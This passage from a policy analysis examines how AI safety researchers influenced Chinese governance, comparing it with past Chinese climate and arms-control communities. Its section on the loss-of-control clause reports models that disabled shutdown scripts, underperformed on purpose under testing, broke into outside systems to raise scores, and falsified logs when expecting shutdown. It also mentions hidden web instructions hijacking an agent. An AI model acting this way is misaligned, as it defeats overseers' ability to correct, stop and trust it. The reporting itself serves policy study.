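- the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and CCID, two research bodies under the industry ministry

The new city institutes in Beijing and Shanghai were not on the list, although Zeng belongs to the Institute of Automation and Shanghai AI Lab is a member. CCID was the most surprising choice because it had done little on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suspect that it provides administrative help or represents industry's interests.

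At its launch, CnAISDA had no named director. Its website listed ten experts without explaining their roles. The best known are Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, and the others include Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Wei Kai of CAICT. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was not listed, but she announced the association in Paris and defended it in the press. Together they can reach scientists, the cabinet and the foreign ministry, which few groups of alignment researchers anywhere can do.

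In 2025 CnAISDA had no laboratory, staff or budget of its own. Its website existed only in English, and its address and phone number belonged to Tsinghua. Britain's AI safety institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's members test models, but the association itself doesn't, and it can't require companies to submit models for testing.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) calls CnAISDA "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". Singer and colleagues wrote that article too, so it isn't a second opinion. But DigiChina's independent description supports this view, because CnAISDA itself said its job was to represent China in dialogue with foreign institutes.

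The association later gained some official standing at home. In July 2025 it organised the first main session on safety at the World AI Conference, where Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said the association had government support. At the same session it released revised voluntary commitments for AI companies. These include preventing risks "in frontier fields" but do not define those risks, which makes that commitment very easy to meet.

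Diplomacy probably explains why the government supported CnAISDA, but it doesn't fully explain the association's purpose. France and India announced their own institutes a month earlier, and neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. Beijing could have joined the international talks with a body like theirs, but CnAISDA's founding document calls for early warnings about AI systems that pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The most likely reason is that Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu cared about these risks and helped shape the association.

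### A laboratory director writes standards

Zhou Bowen's influence is more practical. On March 20, 2026, TC260 set up an AI safety working group, WG9, with Zhou as chair. Another group had previously done most of this work, alongside quantum computing and other new technologies. Haas thought experts had lasting influence once they held posts inside official bodies. Zhou now holds such a post and still runs a laboratory that studies deception and self-replication in AI.

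A standard turns a general worry into a procedure. For example, TC260's framework says that people should be able to stop an AI system. A standard on agents could require testers to give the stop command at several points during a task, record how long the agent takes to stop, and fail any agent that alters the command. Most standards are voluntary at first, but regulators can cite them in rules and companies can write them into contracts.

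WG9's first tasks are more ordinary than Zhou's research. The priorities that TC260 published in April 2026 were:

- grading the risks of AI applications
- measuring how mature an organisation's AI security is
- companion chatbots
- the safety of agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

Loss of control is not a separate item, though it could come up under agents or guardrails. AI Safety in China describes a 90-page TC260 report on agents that covers 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks and agents using tools without permission. The report also recommends limits on how far an agent may act by itself and ways for people to intervene.

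Zhou can't decide the group's agenda alone, because his four vice-chairs come from state bodies with their own priorities. His laboratory, Shanghai AI Lab, also trains large models, so it has an interest in standards that its own models can meet. Triolo adds that there is little public evidence that the lab can legally demand access to a competitor's model before release.

Concordia AI has also joined WG9. Lao Mein complained in 2023 that it did only field-building, and three years later it helps write national standards. It joined after years of research, testing and convening, which suggests that supporters can reach policymaking through an organisation as well as through individual researchers. Its membership is too recent to identify any standard it has changed.

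### Where did the loss-of-control clause come from?

Version 3.0 of the framework includes a principle on "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", which calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. Much of this came from China's leaders. The Politburo had called for monitoring, warning and emergency response in April 2025, and Xi had used almost the same words about human control two months before the framework came out.

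The underlying danger was already in the framework in 2024, as a scenario in which an AI gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. Two parts of this scenario resemble earlier statements by Chinese scientists. In March 2024, six months before version 1.0, the dialogue that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped lead called for a ban on AI that copies itself without approval. In 2021, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen warned that a system might develop a consciousness beyond human control.

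The mention of self-awareness suggests the influence of Chinese scientists such as Huang and Gao, or of popular ideas about AI, more than of recent technical research. Many alignment researchers think that an AI could seek power without being conscious, because power helps with almost any goal. A drafter who worked only from their papers would have had little reason to mention self-awareness. This inference rests only on a resemblance, though, not on a citation.

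The list of participants in version 2.0 is better evidence of expert influence. Sheehan and Singer report that its acknowledgements include leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. We can tell from such a list who had a chance to comment, but not who wrote a particular sentence.

After version 2.0 came out, the CAC's website posted a commentary on it by Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab. According to China Daily, he wrote that the main aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control, and called this a "major leap". The CAC evidently trusted someone from a safety-minded laboratory to explain the document, but that doesn't prove he helped write it. Scholars who praise a regulator's work on its own website may also exaggerate the work's novelty.

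Two months later, researchers had another route to the CAC through Zeng's report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Zeng's team and Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Lab contributed to the report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, along with people from Tencent and other companies. The CAC therefore had a detailed account of frontier risks from these researchers ten months before it guided version 3.0.

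The newest evidence in version 3.0 seems to come mostly from abroad. A separate box cites "industry reports" that some models changed or disabled scripts that would have shut them down, that others did worse on purpose when they noticed they were being tested, and that models broke into real outside systems to raise their test scores. The box names no company or researcher, but the last example closely matches the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models that July.

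Chinese researchers had found similar behaviour by then. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks they could finish only by doing something harmful. Eight misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time, and agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid their mistakes. A group at Fudan University found that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing.

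The drafters may have known this work and still preferred examples from industry, since a break-in at a real company is easier to explain to an official than an experiment. Either way, the clause can be traced to Chinese leaders, senior scientists and foreign incidents, but not to any named Chinese alignment paper.

### Would regulators have acted anyway?

The CAC wanted control over AI long before it mentioned self-replication. People close to the regulators told Graylin that in practice "safety" still means security and control of information, and he found that Chinese AI companies mostly did not treat loss of control as a priority. Triolo, writing in the same publication, was more impressed by how far thinking had moved in a year. They may have met different people, because safety institutes and product teams both attend the conference.

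Concern about social stability explains most of the binding rules. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies finished a regulation on AI companions. The regulation, in force since July 15, bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14. Officials could worry about lonely teenagers without worrying about misaligned AI. But concern about stability doesn't explain why anyone would write about AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control.

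Incidents explain the speed of the work on agents. OpenClaw, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a user's computer, spread quickly in China in early 2026. AI Safety in China gives the sequence of official reactions:

1. On February 5 the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of security risks in some versions.
2. In mid-March CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data, and that it could misunderstand what its user wanted.
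3. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about the software, and the phrase drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote.
4. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing OpenClaw safely.

WG9 was founded during this alarm, but TC260 had probably planned it earlier, since a new working group takes time to arrange. The publicity must still have made agents an easy choice of priority. The incidents mainly sped up existing work, since thirteen companies had already signed commitments on agent safety in early February.

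In May the CAC issued joint guidelines on agents, asking developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines mention "operational loss of control" and give users the final say over an agent's decisions. These measures would help against a deceptive AI, but they would make as much sense for one that deletes the wrong files. Regulators would probably have written something similar even without any alignment researchers.

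China has also acted in response to American models. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to Chinese infrastructure, and version 3.0 contains a long section on automated cyberattacks. A government can respond to such a threat by improving its defences and developing its own models faster. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American firms (The News International, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

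Sheehan and Singer doubt that the framework is mainly a message to foreigners, though TC260 publishes it in English as well as Chinese. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later, and the first version had already led to domestic standards.

Version 1.0 appeared in September 2024, before OpenClaw, Mythos or the break-in at Hugging Face, so none of them can explain why it mentioned an AI that copies itself and seeks power. The best explanation for that passage is the influence of experts, whether Chinese or foreign. Incidents better explain the additions made in 2026, because by then the drafters could describe what models had already done.

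### Which policies bear the researchers' mark?

Expert concern shows most clearly in CnAISDA, because identifiable experts campaigned for it and gave it a purpose that diplomacy alone didn't require. Such concern probably also influenced the passages on loss of control in TC260's framework and the advice to keep knowledge about weapons out of training data. The same is probably true of CAICT's updated safety benchmark of February 2026, which added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. However, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new subjects.

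Content rules, labels for synthetic media, protections for children and the OpenClaw warnings would almost certainly exist even without an alignment community. The agent guidelines would probably exist too, perhaps with less attention to human control.

It is less clear whether expert concern shaped China's new rules on ethics review. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies told universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they begin, with a second review by experts for certain high-risk projects. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped this exception. The rules grew out of research ethics more than alignment, but safety researchers can still make use of them. DeepSeek now requires its ethics committee to approve the release of its riskier models. Such a committee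 could stop a dangerous release if its members understood the danger and the company accepted their decision.

Lao Mein hoped that expert concern would change what the state does about advanced AI. So far that concern has changed what officials write and whom they consult, but it hasn't produced a binding rule requiring developers to prove that people can control a model before releasing it. Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want a national AI law to include such duties, with monitoring, early warning and measures against catastrophic loss of control. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that China was not ready for a single AI law.

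## Have funders built influential research communities in China before?

Foreign foundations and scientists began working with small groups of Chinese experts on nuclear arms control in the 1980s and on climate change in the late 1990s. Both groups grew, won respect and reached China's leaders, much as Lao Mein hoped alignment researchers would. But the leading figures were already senior, the Chinese state employed most of the experts, and leaders acted on their advice mainly when it suited other national interests.

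### How climate change became China's own problem

The analyst Kyle Chan argues in *How China became climate-pilled* (2026) that Chinese leaders saw climate change as mostly other countries' problem until the late 2000s, when they understood what it would do to China. He thinks policymakers need to change their view of severe AI risks in the same way, so that they act for China's sake and not because foreigners ask them to. He adds that they don't have to expect superintelligence soon to worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks or systems that run out of control.

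China's early attitude to climate talks resembles its present attitude to calls for slower AI development. China helped found the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, in 1988, but it resisted binding limits on its own emissions. Peak electricity demand often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 per cent in those years, and leaders feared that limits would hold back growth. Some Chinese commentators called climate policy a Western "low-carbon conspiracy".

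Chan's main evidence for a turning point is the National Assessment Report on Climate Change, which twelve government agencies published in 2006 after four years of work. The agencies found that climate change already threatened China's ecosystems and food supply, partly through worse droughts. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan, and talk of a conspiracy died away, possibly because censors suppressed it.

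The change was more gradual than this suggests. In 2007, a year after the assessment came out, President Hu Jintao still said that rich countries should cut emissions first and that developing countries had to prioritize growth. The assessment may have shifted leaders' domestic goals well before it affected what they would promise abroad.

Chinese scientists with international experience had a direct route to the government. Qin Dahe, a glaciologist, ran China's weather service while he co-chaired the IPCC's working group on the physical science, so leaders could hear the panel's conclusions from one of their own officials. In *Controlled Exchanges*, the historian Zuoyue Wang (2019) sees climate as following an earlier pattern in nuclear arms control. American scientists raised the subject first, and Chinese scientists then studied it for themselves, joined the international work and persuaded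 their government to act. Wang's research is on arms control and mentions climate only in passing, so it gives Chan limited support.

### What foreign money added

In 1999 the American Packard Foundation gave $22.2 million to create the China Sustainable Energy Program, which paid for research, training and policy work inside China. By 2015 the programme had supported 1,560 projects at more than 440 organisations, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Sustainable Energy in China*. The grant-maker behind it now operates as Energy Foundation China. State Armor, an American advocacy group hostile to the foundation, put its 2023 revenue at over $84 million in *Who Is Energy Foundation China* (2025).

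Much of this money went to people whom officials already consulted. *Energy Foundation*, the Hewlett Foundation's page about one of its grantees, describes the main strategy in China as paying for policy work through government-sponsored research institutes. One aim was to get strong energy and climate goals into the five-year plan that began in 2016. An institute that already advised a ministry could use a grant to work out a renewable energy target, and the ministry could put it in the plan, without anyone having to build a respected community first.

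The grants probably did more to show officials what to do than to convince them that climate change mattered. *An Accidental Climate Revolution* (Ding, with Deborah Seligsohn, 2026) describes a visit to Beijing by the former American vice president Al Gore in June 2010. Gore spent nearly eight hours showing slides of melting glaciers and collapsing bridges to 300 officials, executives, activists and volunteers. Almost everyone who asked a question said they knew the problem and wanted to hear the solution. Gore offered little beyond a few words about wind and solar power. By then the Packard programme had been funding work on solutions for about a decade, and it ran workshops on subjects such as efficient appliances, electric utilities and green buildings.

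Packard's money arrived seven years before the national assessment, which is consistent with Lao Mein's argument. But China had joined the IPCC 11 years before the money arrived, and government agencies carried out the assessment. Foreign grants may help to explain why China had detailed proposals ready once its leaders wanted some, but they can't explain why it had climate scientists.

China had other reasons to build solar panels and electric cars. It imports more oil and gas than any other country, and Chan agrees that energy security matters a great deal. He thinks it can't be the whole explanation, because China is trying to use less coal, which it has in abundance, and to cut emissions from steel, aluminium and cement. But coal also causes smog, and the Hewlett Foundation notes that Chinese policymakers had made cleaner air a national imperative. The government might therefore have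 wanted to burn less coal even if it didn't care about the climate.

Ding and Seligsohn doubt that China wants to lead on climate. China installs more wind and solar power each year than the rest of the world combined, but its latest climate pledge was modest, and its delegates resisted stronger language at the 2025 UN summit. Officials may sincerely believe the science and still act most when doing so also helps industry and energy security.

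### Bomb designers take up arms control

Nuclear arms control is closer to AI safety in some ways, because it involved a few technical experts, much secrecy and a rival power. The Chinese state created the first jobs in the field. China joined the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, in 1980 and needed people who could follow the discussions. In 1982 the foreign ministry set up a disarmament division with five officials who were broadly familiar with international organisations. The army, the defence industry and several research institutes soon formed small groups too.

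Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, traced this community's growth from a handful of people to several hundred. He concluded that it grew largely in reaction to outside events: negotiations China had joined, treaties it had to comply with, changes in American policy, and meetings with foreign experts. At a conference series that began in Beijing in 1988, for example, Chinese attendance rose from 58 to 97 by 2000, and foreign attendance from 8 to 50.

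Some of the early specialists advised the foreign ministry without pay. Medeiros reports that the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston learned of one such group from interviews in China in 1998. Its members were five men in the aerospace ministry, who also spent ten days by the sea each year presenting papers to one another. They already had prestigious jobs in the missile industry, so although Lao Mein thought that people in China look down on volunteers, their unpaid work can't have looked like a failure to find a job. Johnston also published the first account of the foreign ministry's "preliminary meetings", where 30 to 40 experts from across the system discussed how China might respond to new developments abroad.

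Friendship between scientists gave access to the most senior experts. Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist and veteran government adviser on nuclear weapons, was also China's official adviser on a particle collider in Beijing. During a visit in May 1988, he met about 30 Chinese scientists and analysts on behalf of an arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. The group included Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. Wang reports that they first asked who funded the committee. Panofsky said that private foundations and the academy itself did, and one of the Chinese participants replied that no organisation in China supported such research.

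Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's nuclear weapons project, mattered most, but he stayed away. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate who knew both men, arranged for Panofsky to have lunch with Zhu the next day. Zhu said he would do his best. He obtained clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and formal talks began that October. Zhu didn't attend them, but the Chinese participants reported to him every night and he suggested what to ask next.

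In 1991 Zhu became chairman of a new Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, whose members all worked for the government. He declined to seek foreign foundation money for its research. He also helped make arms control physics a branch of applied physics, with its own students. The field gained recognition because Zhu, one of the country's most trusted scientists, wanted it, and the junior posts came afterwards.

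Foreign foundations paid for other parts of the community. The sums were small by the standards of climate philanthropy.

| Funder | Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | 1994–1999 | $250,250 in five grants | An arms control programme at Fudan University in Shanghai |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2005 | More than $1 million | Training security experts, including $250,000 over three years for Tsinghua University |
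| Ford, Carnegie, MacArthur and Ploughshares | 1990s | "Relatively modest amounts" | Learning opportunities for specialists in China's weapons laboratories |

The first two rows come from the MacArthur Foundation's *Fudan University, Center for American Studies* and *MacArthur Awards More Than $1 Million* (2005). The foundation also reported in *MacArthur Invests in China* that it had spent $10.8 million on conservation, human rights and security projects related to China, of which only $2.6 million went directly to Chinese organisations.

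The grants in the last row may have been the best value. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Arms Control in China Today* says the Chinese scientists who benefited have risen through the bureaucracy. The Union campaigns for arms control, so it has reason to think well of such grants, but the account is plausible. These scientists already worked in state laboratories, so a little training could affect decisions there for decades, whereas Lao Mein's ten graduates in Shanghai would not start from such positions.

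### Did the experts persuade China to stop testing?

China had long opposed nuclear test bans. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere in 1963, Zhu wrote a report that called the treaty "a big scam". In 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who took part in the talks with Zhu's group, later listed China's signature among their achievements.

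Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, give others most of the credit for China's decision to sign. They found that the army and the weapons scientists wanted more tests first, while the foreign ministry argued that refusing to sign would damage China's image as a responsible power. The leadership sided with the ministry. Foreign pressure was heavy by then. Japan had suspended grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, neighbours in Central Asia had complained about environmental damage, and after January 1996 no other country was testing.

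Zhu and his colleagues also used their knowledge of arms control to help China build better weapons. Wang reports that in 1986 they expected the Americans to propose a complete test ban, so they persuaded the government to speed up underground tests. They did so again in 1992. China carried out six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, more than twice its usual rate, and announced a moratorium within hours of the last one.

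This advice may still have made the treaty easier to accept, since a government can give up testing more easily once its scientists have the data they need. Zou Yunhua, a military officer who assisted Zhu and worked with Panofsky in California, wrote in January 1994 that a complete ban was inevitable. She may not have favoured one, but a warning like hers could give the army time to prepare.

Panofsky made the narrower claim that the talks had probably helped persuade China to stop insisting on "peaceful" (civilian) nuclear explosions, and so to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. But Chinese negotiators raised the subject again in the test-ban talks of 1994 to 1996, and dropped their main objections only after China had announced it would test just once more. Gill and Medeiros think the demand was probably in part a way to gain time. If so, the talks with Panofsky can't have settled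 the issue.

Johnston's 1996 article *Learning Versus Adaptation* distinguishes leaders who learn, by coming to believe that arms control makes their country safer, from leaders who adapt, by keeping their old aims and responding to new pressures. The test-ban decision looks mostly like adaptation, because China finished its tests first and, as Gill and Medeiros note, explained the decision in terms of national interest. Zhu himself seems to have learned something. He had spent his career making nuclear weapons, but in 1991 he told the Americans that people had exaggerated their military significance.

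Experts can also use their influence in ways that disappoint their foreign supporters. At unofficial talks in Shanghai, one Chinese participant blamed the United States for making an arms race unavoidable. Senior officials later received a summary of the Chinese experts' views, and the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks it highly likely that these views contributed to China's decision to suspend official talks. *The Ford Foundation and the Development of International Relations in China* describes a similar result in international relations, an academic field that Ford helped to build in China. The networks Ford funded drew China into the existing international order but also encouraged Chinese challenges to it.

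### How well do the four links fit?

| Link | Climate | Nuclear arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Money creates jobs | Foreign grants paid for many projects, largely at established institutions | The state created the posts; foreign grants paid for some training and university programmes |
| Jobs create a respected community | Leading scientists already had standing | Bomb and missile designers already had standing |
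| The community changes elite opinion | Probably, through the national assessment | It told leaders what was coming; there is less sign that it changed their aims |
| Elite opinion changes policy | Yes, especially where energy security and industry gained too | Diplomats and foreign pressure seem to have decided the test ban |

The later links look stronger than the earlier ones, especially for climate. Foreign donors and scientists succeeded most clearly when they helped people already inside Chinese institutions. The first Chinese scientists to warn about advanced AI were also established figures.

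### Where does the comparison with AI fail?

The 2006 climate assessment could cite droughts and failing ecosystems in China, and anyone in Beijing could see the smog. No AI system has done comparable damage in China, and the best-known escape involved American models. A national assessment of AI risk would have to rely on laboratory tests and forecasts, which officials can more easily doubt. Leaders will sometimes act without a disaster at home, as they did on arms control, but in that case foreign governments were making it damaging to refuse.

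Chan's domestic turn may have begun anyway. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech, describes the speech as his first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. But it remains unclear whether China's leaders are worried about alignment. Official recognition can also come long before costly action. On climate, 23 years passed between the founding of the IPCC and the 2011 five-year plan.

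New donors also face more obstacles than Packard or MacArthur did. Packard's gift and MacArthur's grants to Fudan and Tsinghua came before the Overseas NGO Law took effect in 2017. Energy Foundation China's revenue suggests that an established funder can still operate on a large scale, though some of that revenue may not become grants in China. The US government creates obstacles too. Wagner and Simon (2026) point out that it has disclosure rules, funding restrictions and penalties for scientists who work with China, but hasn't told them which projects are clearly safe. Suspicion has ended such work before, as in 1999, when accusations that China had stolen nuclear secrets stopped a programme in which weapons laboratories from both countries developed ways to keep nuclear material secure.

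Chinese companies can make a lot of money from climate policy. At the 2025 UN climate summit in Belém, Brazil, Li (2026), in *Made in China*, noticed that the only electric cars on the streets came from two Chinese manufacturers, BYD and Great Wall Motors. But a company that delays an AI model for more safety tests may lose customers to a faster rival. Missile exports are therefore a better comparison for AI safety than climate policy is. China's cruise missile makers opposed their government's 1997 decision to end sales to Iran because it cost them significant revenue. Medeiros found that American diplomacy did much less to restrain China's missile trade than its nuclear trade, and profits were probably one reason. AI developers have far more money at stake than those missile makers did.

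Foreigners have lost some of their influence because China is now a technological rival. China listened to Panofsky partly because it wanted his help with its collider when its science was years behind. Chinese AI laboratories now have their own experts and publish some of the world's best open-weight models. AI development also lacks the natural stopping point that nuclear testing had. Weapons scientists could finish a series of tests and then accept a limit, but AI developers never have enough capability because a competitor can always build a better model.

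Climate policy can survive poor relations with Washington more easily than limits on AI could. Xi and Trump largely avoided climate at their summit in September 2026 and agreed a deal on coal, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 1 October 2026* (2026). Whatever the United States does, China can keep building wind farms to get cleaner air and import less fuel. If China alone slowed AI development, it would get some protection from its own models but none from American ones.

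Both earlier communities also took a long time to influence policy. China signed the test ban sixteen years after it joined the Conference on Disarmament, and the young scientists whom foundations supported in the 1990s needed decades to reach influential positions. A graduate who started alignment research in 2027 and rose at the same pace might first advise a minister in the 2040s. Donors may not stay that long. *'A big blow'* (Tierney, 2021) reports that MacArthur had decided to stop funding nuclear arms control altogether. By contrast, Zhu needed less than five months to get from lunch with Panofsky to formal talks, because he already had the rank to ask the Central Military Commission for permission.

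## Which kinds of support can work under Chinese conditions?

Jacques Thibodeau titled a 2026 essay *The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China*. The Western field developed around independent non-profits, grants from a few rich donors, public campaigning, and staff who moved between charities and AI companies. Some of these fail in China, but Chinese universities have begun to copy others.

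### Which parts of the Western model carry over?

The biggest gap is the lack of non-profits. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and found no equivalent of the American non-profit sector for AI safety, where a few people can persuade one wealthy patron to fund their work on an unpopular idea for ten years. In China, professors do the comparable work. They start with standing, students and computers, but a professor who needs papers and promotions can't easily spend a decade on something colleagues find odd.

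Chinese and American AI safety researchers also have different habits. Labenz asked a professor in China who had published extensively on AI safety whether people there compared their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, over lunch. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that. The professor also said that people there did not read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about the race to superintelligence, and called it "too political". A recruiter would do better to start with a technical topic, such as a test for deception in language models, than with either of these.

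Public campaigning faces official hostility, at least when it calls for slower development. Lee reports that Chinese state media described the American appeals of September 2026 as a "Cold War playbook". *Local detours on a narrow path* considers true regulatory independence unrealistic in China, where regulators enforce AI rules in campaigns that follow Party or state priorities. That is a reason not to push for an independent watchdog, but better tests would help the existing regulators however independent they are.

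*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* takes a more promising approach. It presents having companies publish safety policies as a reasonable way to carry out the Party's stated goals, and points out that the government already has the tools to require this. None of the leading Chinese companies had such a policy when the paper appeared, but DeepSeek has since published one. The proposal was evidently one that a Chinese company could accept, though this doesn't show that the paper persuaded DeepSeek.

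Tsinghua University has copied a Western model, the AI safety hub, almost unchanged. In these hubs, safety researchers from different organisations work alongside one another. Tsinghua's College of AI launched its hub shortly before the World AI Conference in July 2026, at an event Labenz attended. Speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as their models. They counted about 16 such hubs worldwide and wanted theirs to rank among the best. A European professor on the founding board is moving to Beijing. Unlike its models, the Tsinghua hub belongs to a university, which gives it a lawful host and a famous name but probably less freedom to cause offence.

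### What the options cost and who can run them

| Support | Rough cost | Who can lawfully run it | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| University research post | $72,000 a year | A Chinese university, with a police filing if a foreign non-profit pays | Jobs and a respected community |
| Six-month visit abroad | $35,000 | A foreign university or research centre | A respected community |
| Course | $400 a student | A Chinese company or university | Entry into jobs |
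| Translated book | $10,000 before rights and editing | A Chinese publisher | A respected community, some elite opinion |
| Joint paper or benchmark | $30,000 | Universities and scientific institutes in both countries | A respected community and elite opinion |
| Expert dialogue | $120,000 a meeting | A host abroad, or a Chinese institution at home | Elite opinion and policy |
| Safety services for companies | $300,000 a year, which clients may pay | A Chinese company | Jobs, and company practice directly |

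These costs are rough guesses. The estimate for the post covers a salary of $60,000 plus a fifth for computing and overheads. The visit is estimated at $5,000 a month plus $5,000 for travel, and the course at the salary of one organiser, paid $40,000 a year, who teaches 100 people a year. A 100,000-word book costs $10,000 at ten cents a word. The researchers writing the joint paper already draw salaries, so the money pays for travel and computing. The estimate for the dialogue covers 30 guests at $4,000 each, and the one for the service team covers five people at $60,000 each.

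A foreign non-profit that pays for a course, a translation or a service team inside mainland China would come under the Overseas NGO Law.

### Posts, visits and courses

One more university post would hardly change the volume of Chinese safety research, so donors should care more about which topics they fund than how many posts. At least two topics look neglected.

A study of how Chinese open-weight models spread overseas is one project that might interest Chinese officials. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Chinese regulation applies to the service a company offers, not to the underlying model. Officials and researchers seem comfortable with open weights partly because they think the state could withdraw a dangerous model at home. It could press cloud providers to drop the model, remove it from app stores, and perhaps find hidden operators by their electricity use. No other government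 could do all this, and a model that helps someone make a pathogen abroad could eventually harm people in China.

The other is what character a model should have. Chinese safety researchers mostly want AI that follows clear rules and accepts correction. Labenz asked repeatedly whether anyone was working on a Confucian counterpart to Claude's Constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its model to have, and found nobody. One professor said his generation was probably the weakest in Chinese history on traditional philosophy, because they were all engineers. A joint post in philosophy and computer science would cost no more than an ordinary one, though it might do less for a young researcher's career.

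Visits abroad suit people who have a job to return to. The Tsinghua hub plans to send students abroad and bring foreign residents in. China made it easier to bring them in when it introduced its K visa for foreign scientists and engineers in October 2025. Sending students abroad is harder. *China-related AI safety and governance*, an 80,000 Hours career guide, mentions growing American scrutiny of Chinese researchers' backgrounds. Since September 2020, Britain has also required security vetting for students from China and some other countries who want to do postgraduate work in AI.

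Long visits can also limit careers in China. The guide warns that studying abroad for over six months may disqualify people from certain public-sector jobs there, such as police posts. This could matter for AI safety researchers because the public security ministry has a research institute that helps lead the new standards group on AI safety. For someone who might work there, six months abroad is a safer choice than a one-year master's degree. The best evidence that such training works comes from arms control, where it took decades to produce results.

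A course can produce researchers for less money than a salary can, if enough students change careers. At $400 a student, the cost of one university post for a year would cover 180 students. The course would produce more new researchers than the post if it led more than one of them to move into safety work. But the course doesn't pay them afterwards, so this only works while universities and companies are hiring. CMLKevin and Sun don't report how many of their own students changed careers.

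General translation has become less useful because Chinese media already do much of it. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, an AI Frontiers article by a Centre for the Governance of AI fellow, draws on more than 60 mainland sources that discussed four recent Western essays on advanced AI. The Chinese summaries were credible and conveyed the essays' urgency, but often avoided discussing competition with the United States and the Party's control. When US senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on existential risk with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, several Chinese sites carried a commentary on his fears and his proposal for a Cold War-style treaty. Labenz learned that one large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads the American safety debate every day and writes a report on it.

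A donor can't easily restore the missing passages, since a mainland publisher would have reason to cut them again. Technical manuals rarely contain such passages, so translators' time is better spent on those. Translating into English may be even more useful. Labenz could find no English-language coverage of the Tsinghua launch, although it might have interested people in every hub the speakers named.

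### Joint research, dialogues and services

Chinese researchers can keep up with Western work without writing joint papers. The slides at the Tsinghua launch listed Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute as sources of earlier work or inspiration. Many Chinese papers have close Western counterparts, on subjects such as self-replication and models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

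Shared benchmarks offer results that both sides have reason to believe. Concordia's public risk monitor plots 47 leading models by capability and safety, and FAR.AI, an American research organisation, tests how easily people can break models' safeguards. The monitor and FAR.AI's tests both rank OpenAI and Anthropic first, according to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. FAR.AI found the safeguards on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok easier to break, and those on Chinese models easier still. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, thinks much of the reported gap between American and Chinese companies would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were excluded.

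When FAR.AI's and Concordia's rankings agree, it's harder for a Chinese official to dismiss the first as American propaganda or for an American to dismiss the second as Chinese propaganda. Comparing results this way also requires no exchange of model weights or secret methods. Two teams could agree on a shutdown test, run it separately on the same ten open-weight models, and publish the results on the same day. This would fit the approach that Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel" and considers modest and pragmatic. The teams would mainly need to be careful with the test questions, because a shared set on biological weapons could itself teach people something dangerous.

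Dialogues can reach more senior people, though their results are the hardest to measure. A joint statement, such as those from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, shows what participants were willing to sign but not what they did afterwards. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, suggests a realistic standard for the official talks: each government should learn enough about what the other fears, and what it is doing about it, that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for recklessness. She also wants the two governments to keep the talks separate from their economic disputes. Unofficial meetings could meet the same standard by producing a list of specific fears and tests, even if nobody signed anything.

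Companies may pay for safety services, so a donor's money could go further in this area. Concordia calls itself a social enterprise, and DeepSeek has already paid it for an evaluation. CMLKevin and Sun plan to audit training environments to reduce harm from companies that will train powerful models anyway. They compare the plan to Erowid, a website that gives drug users safety information.

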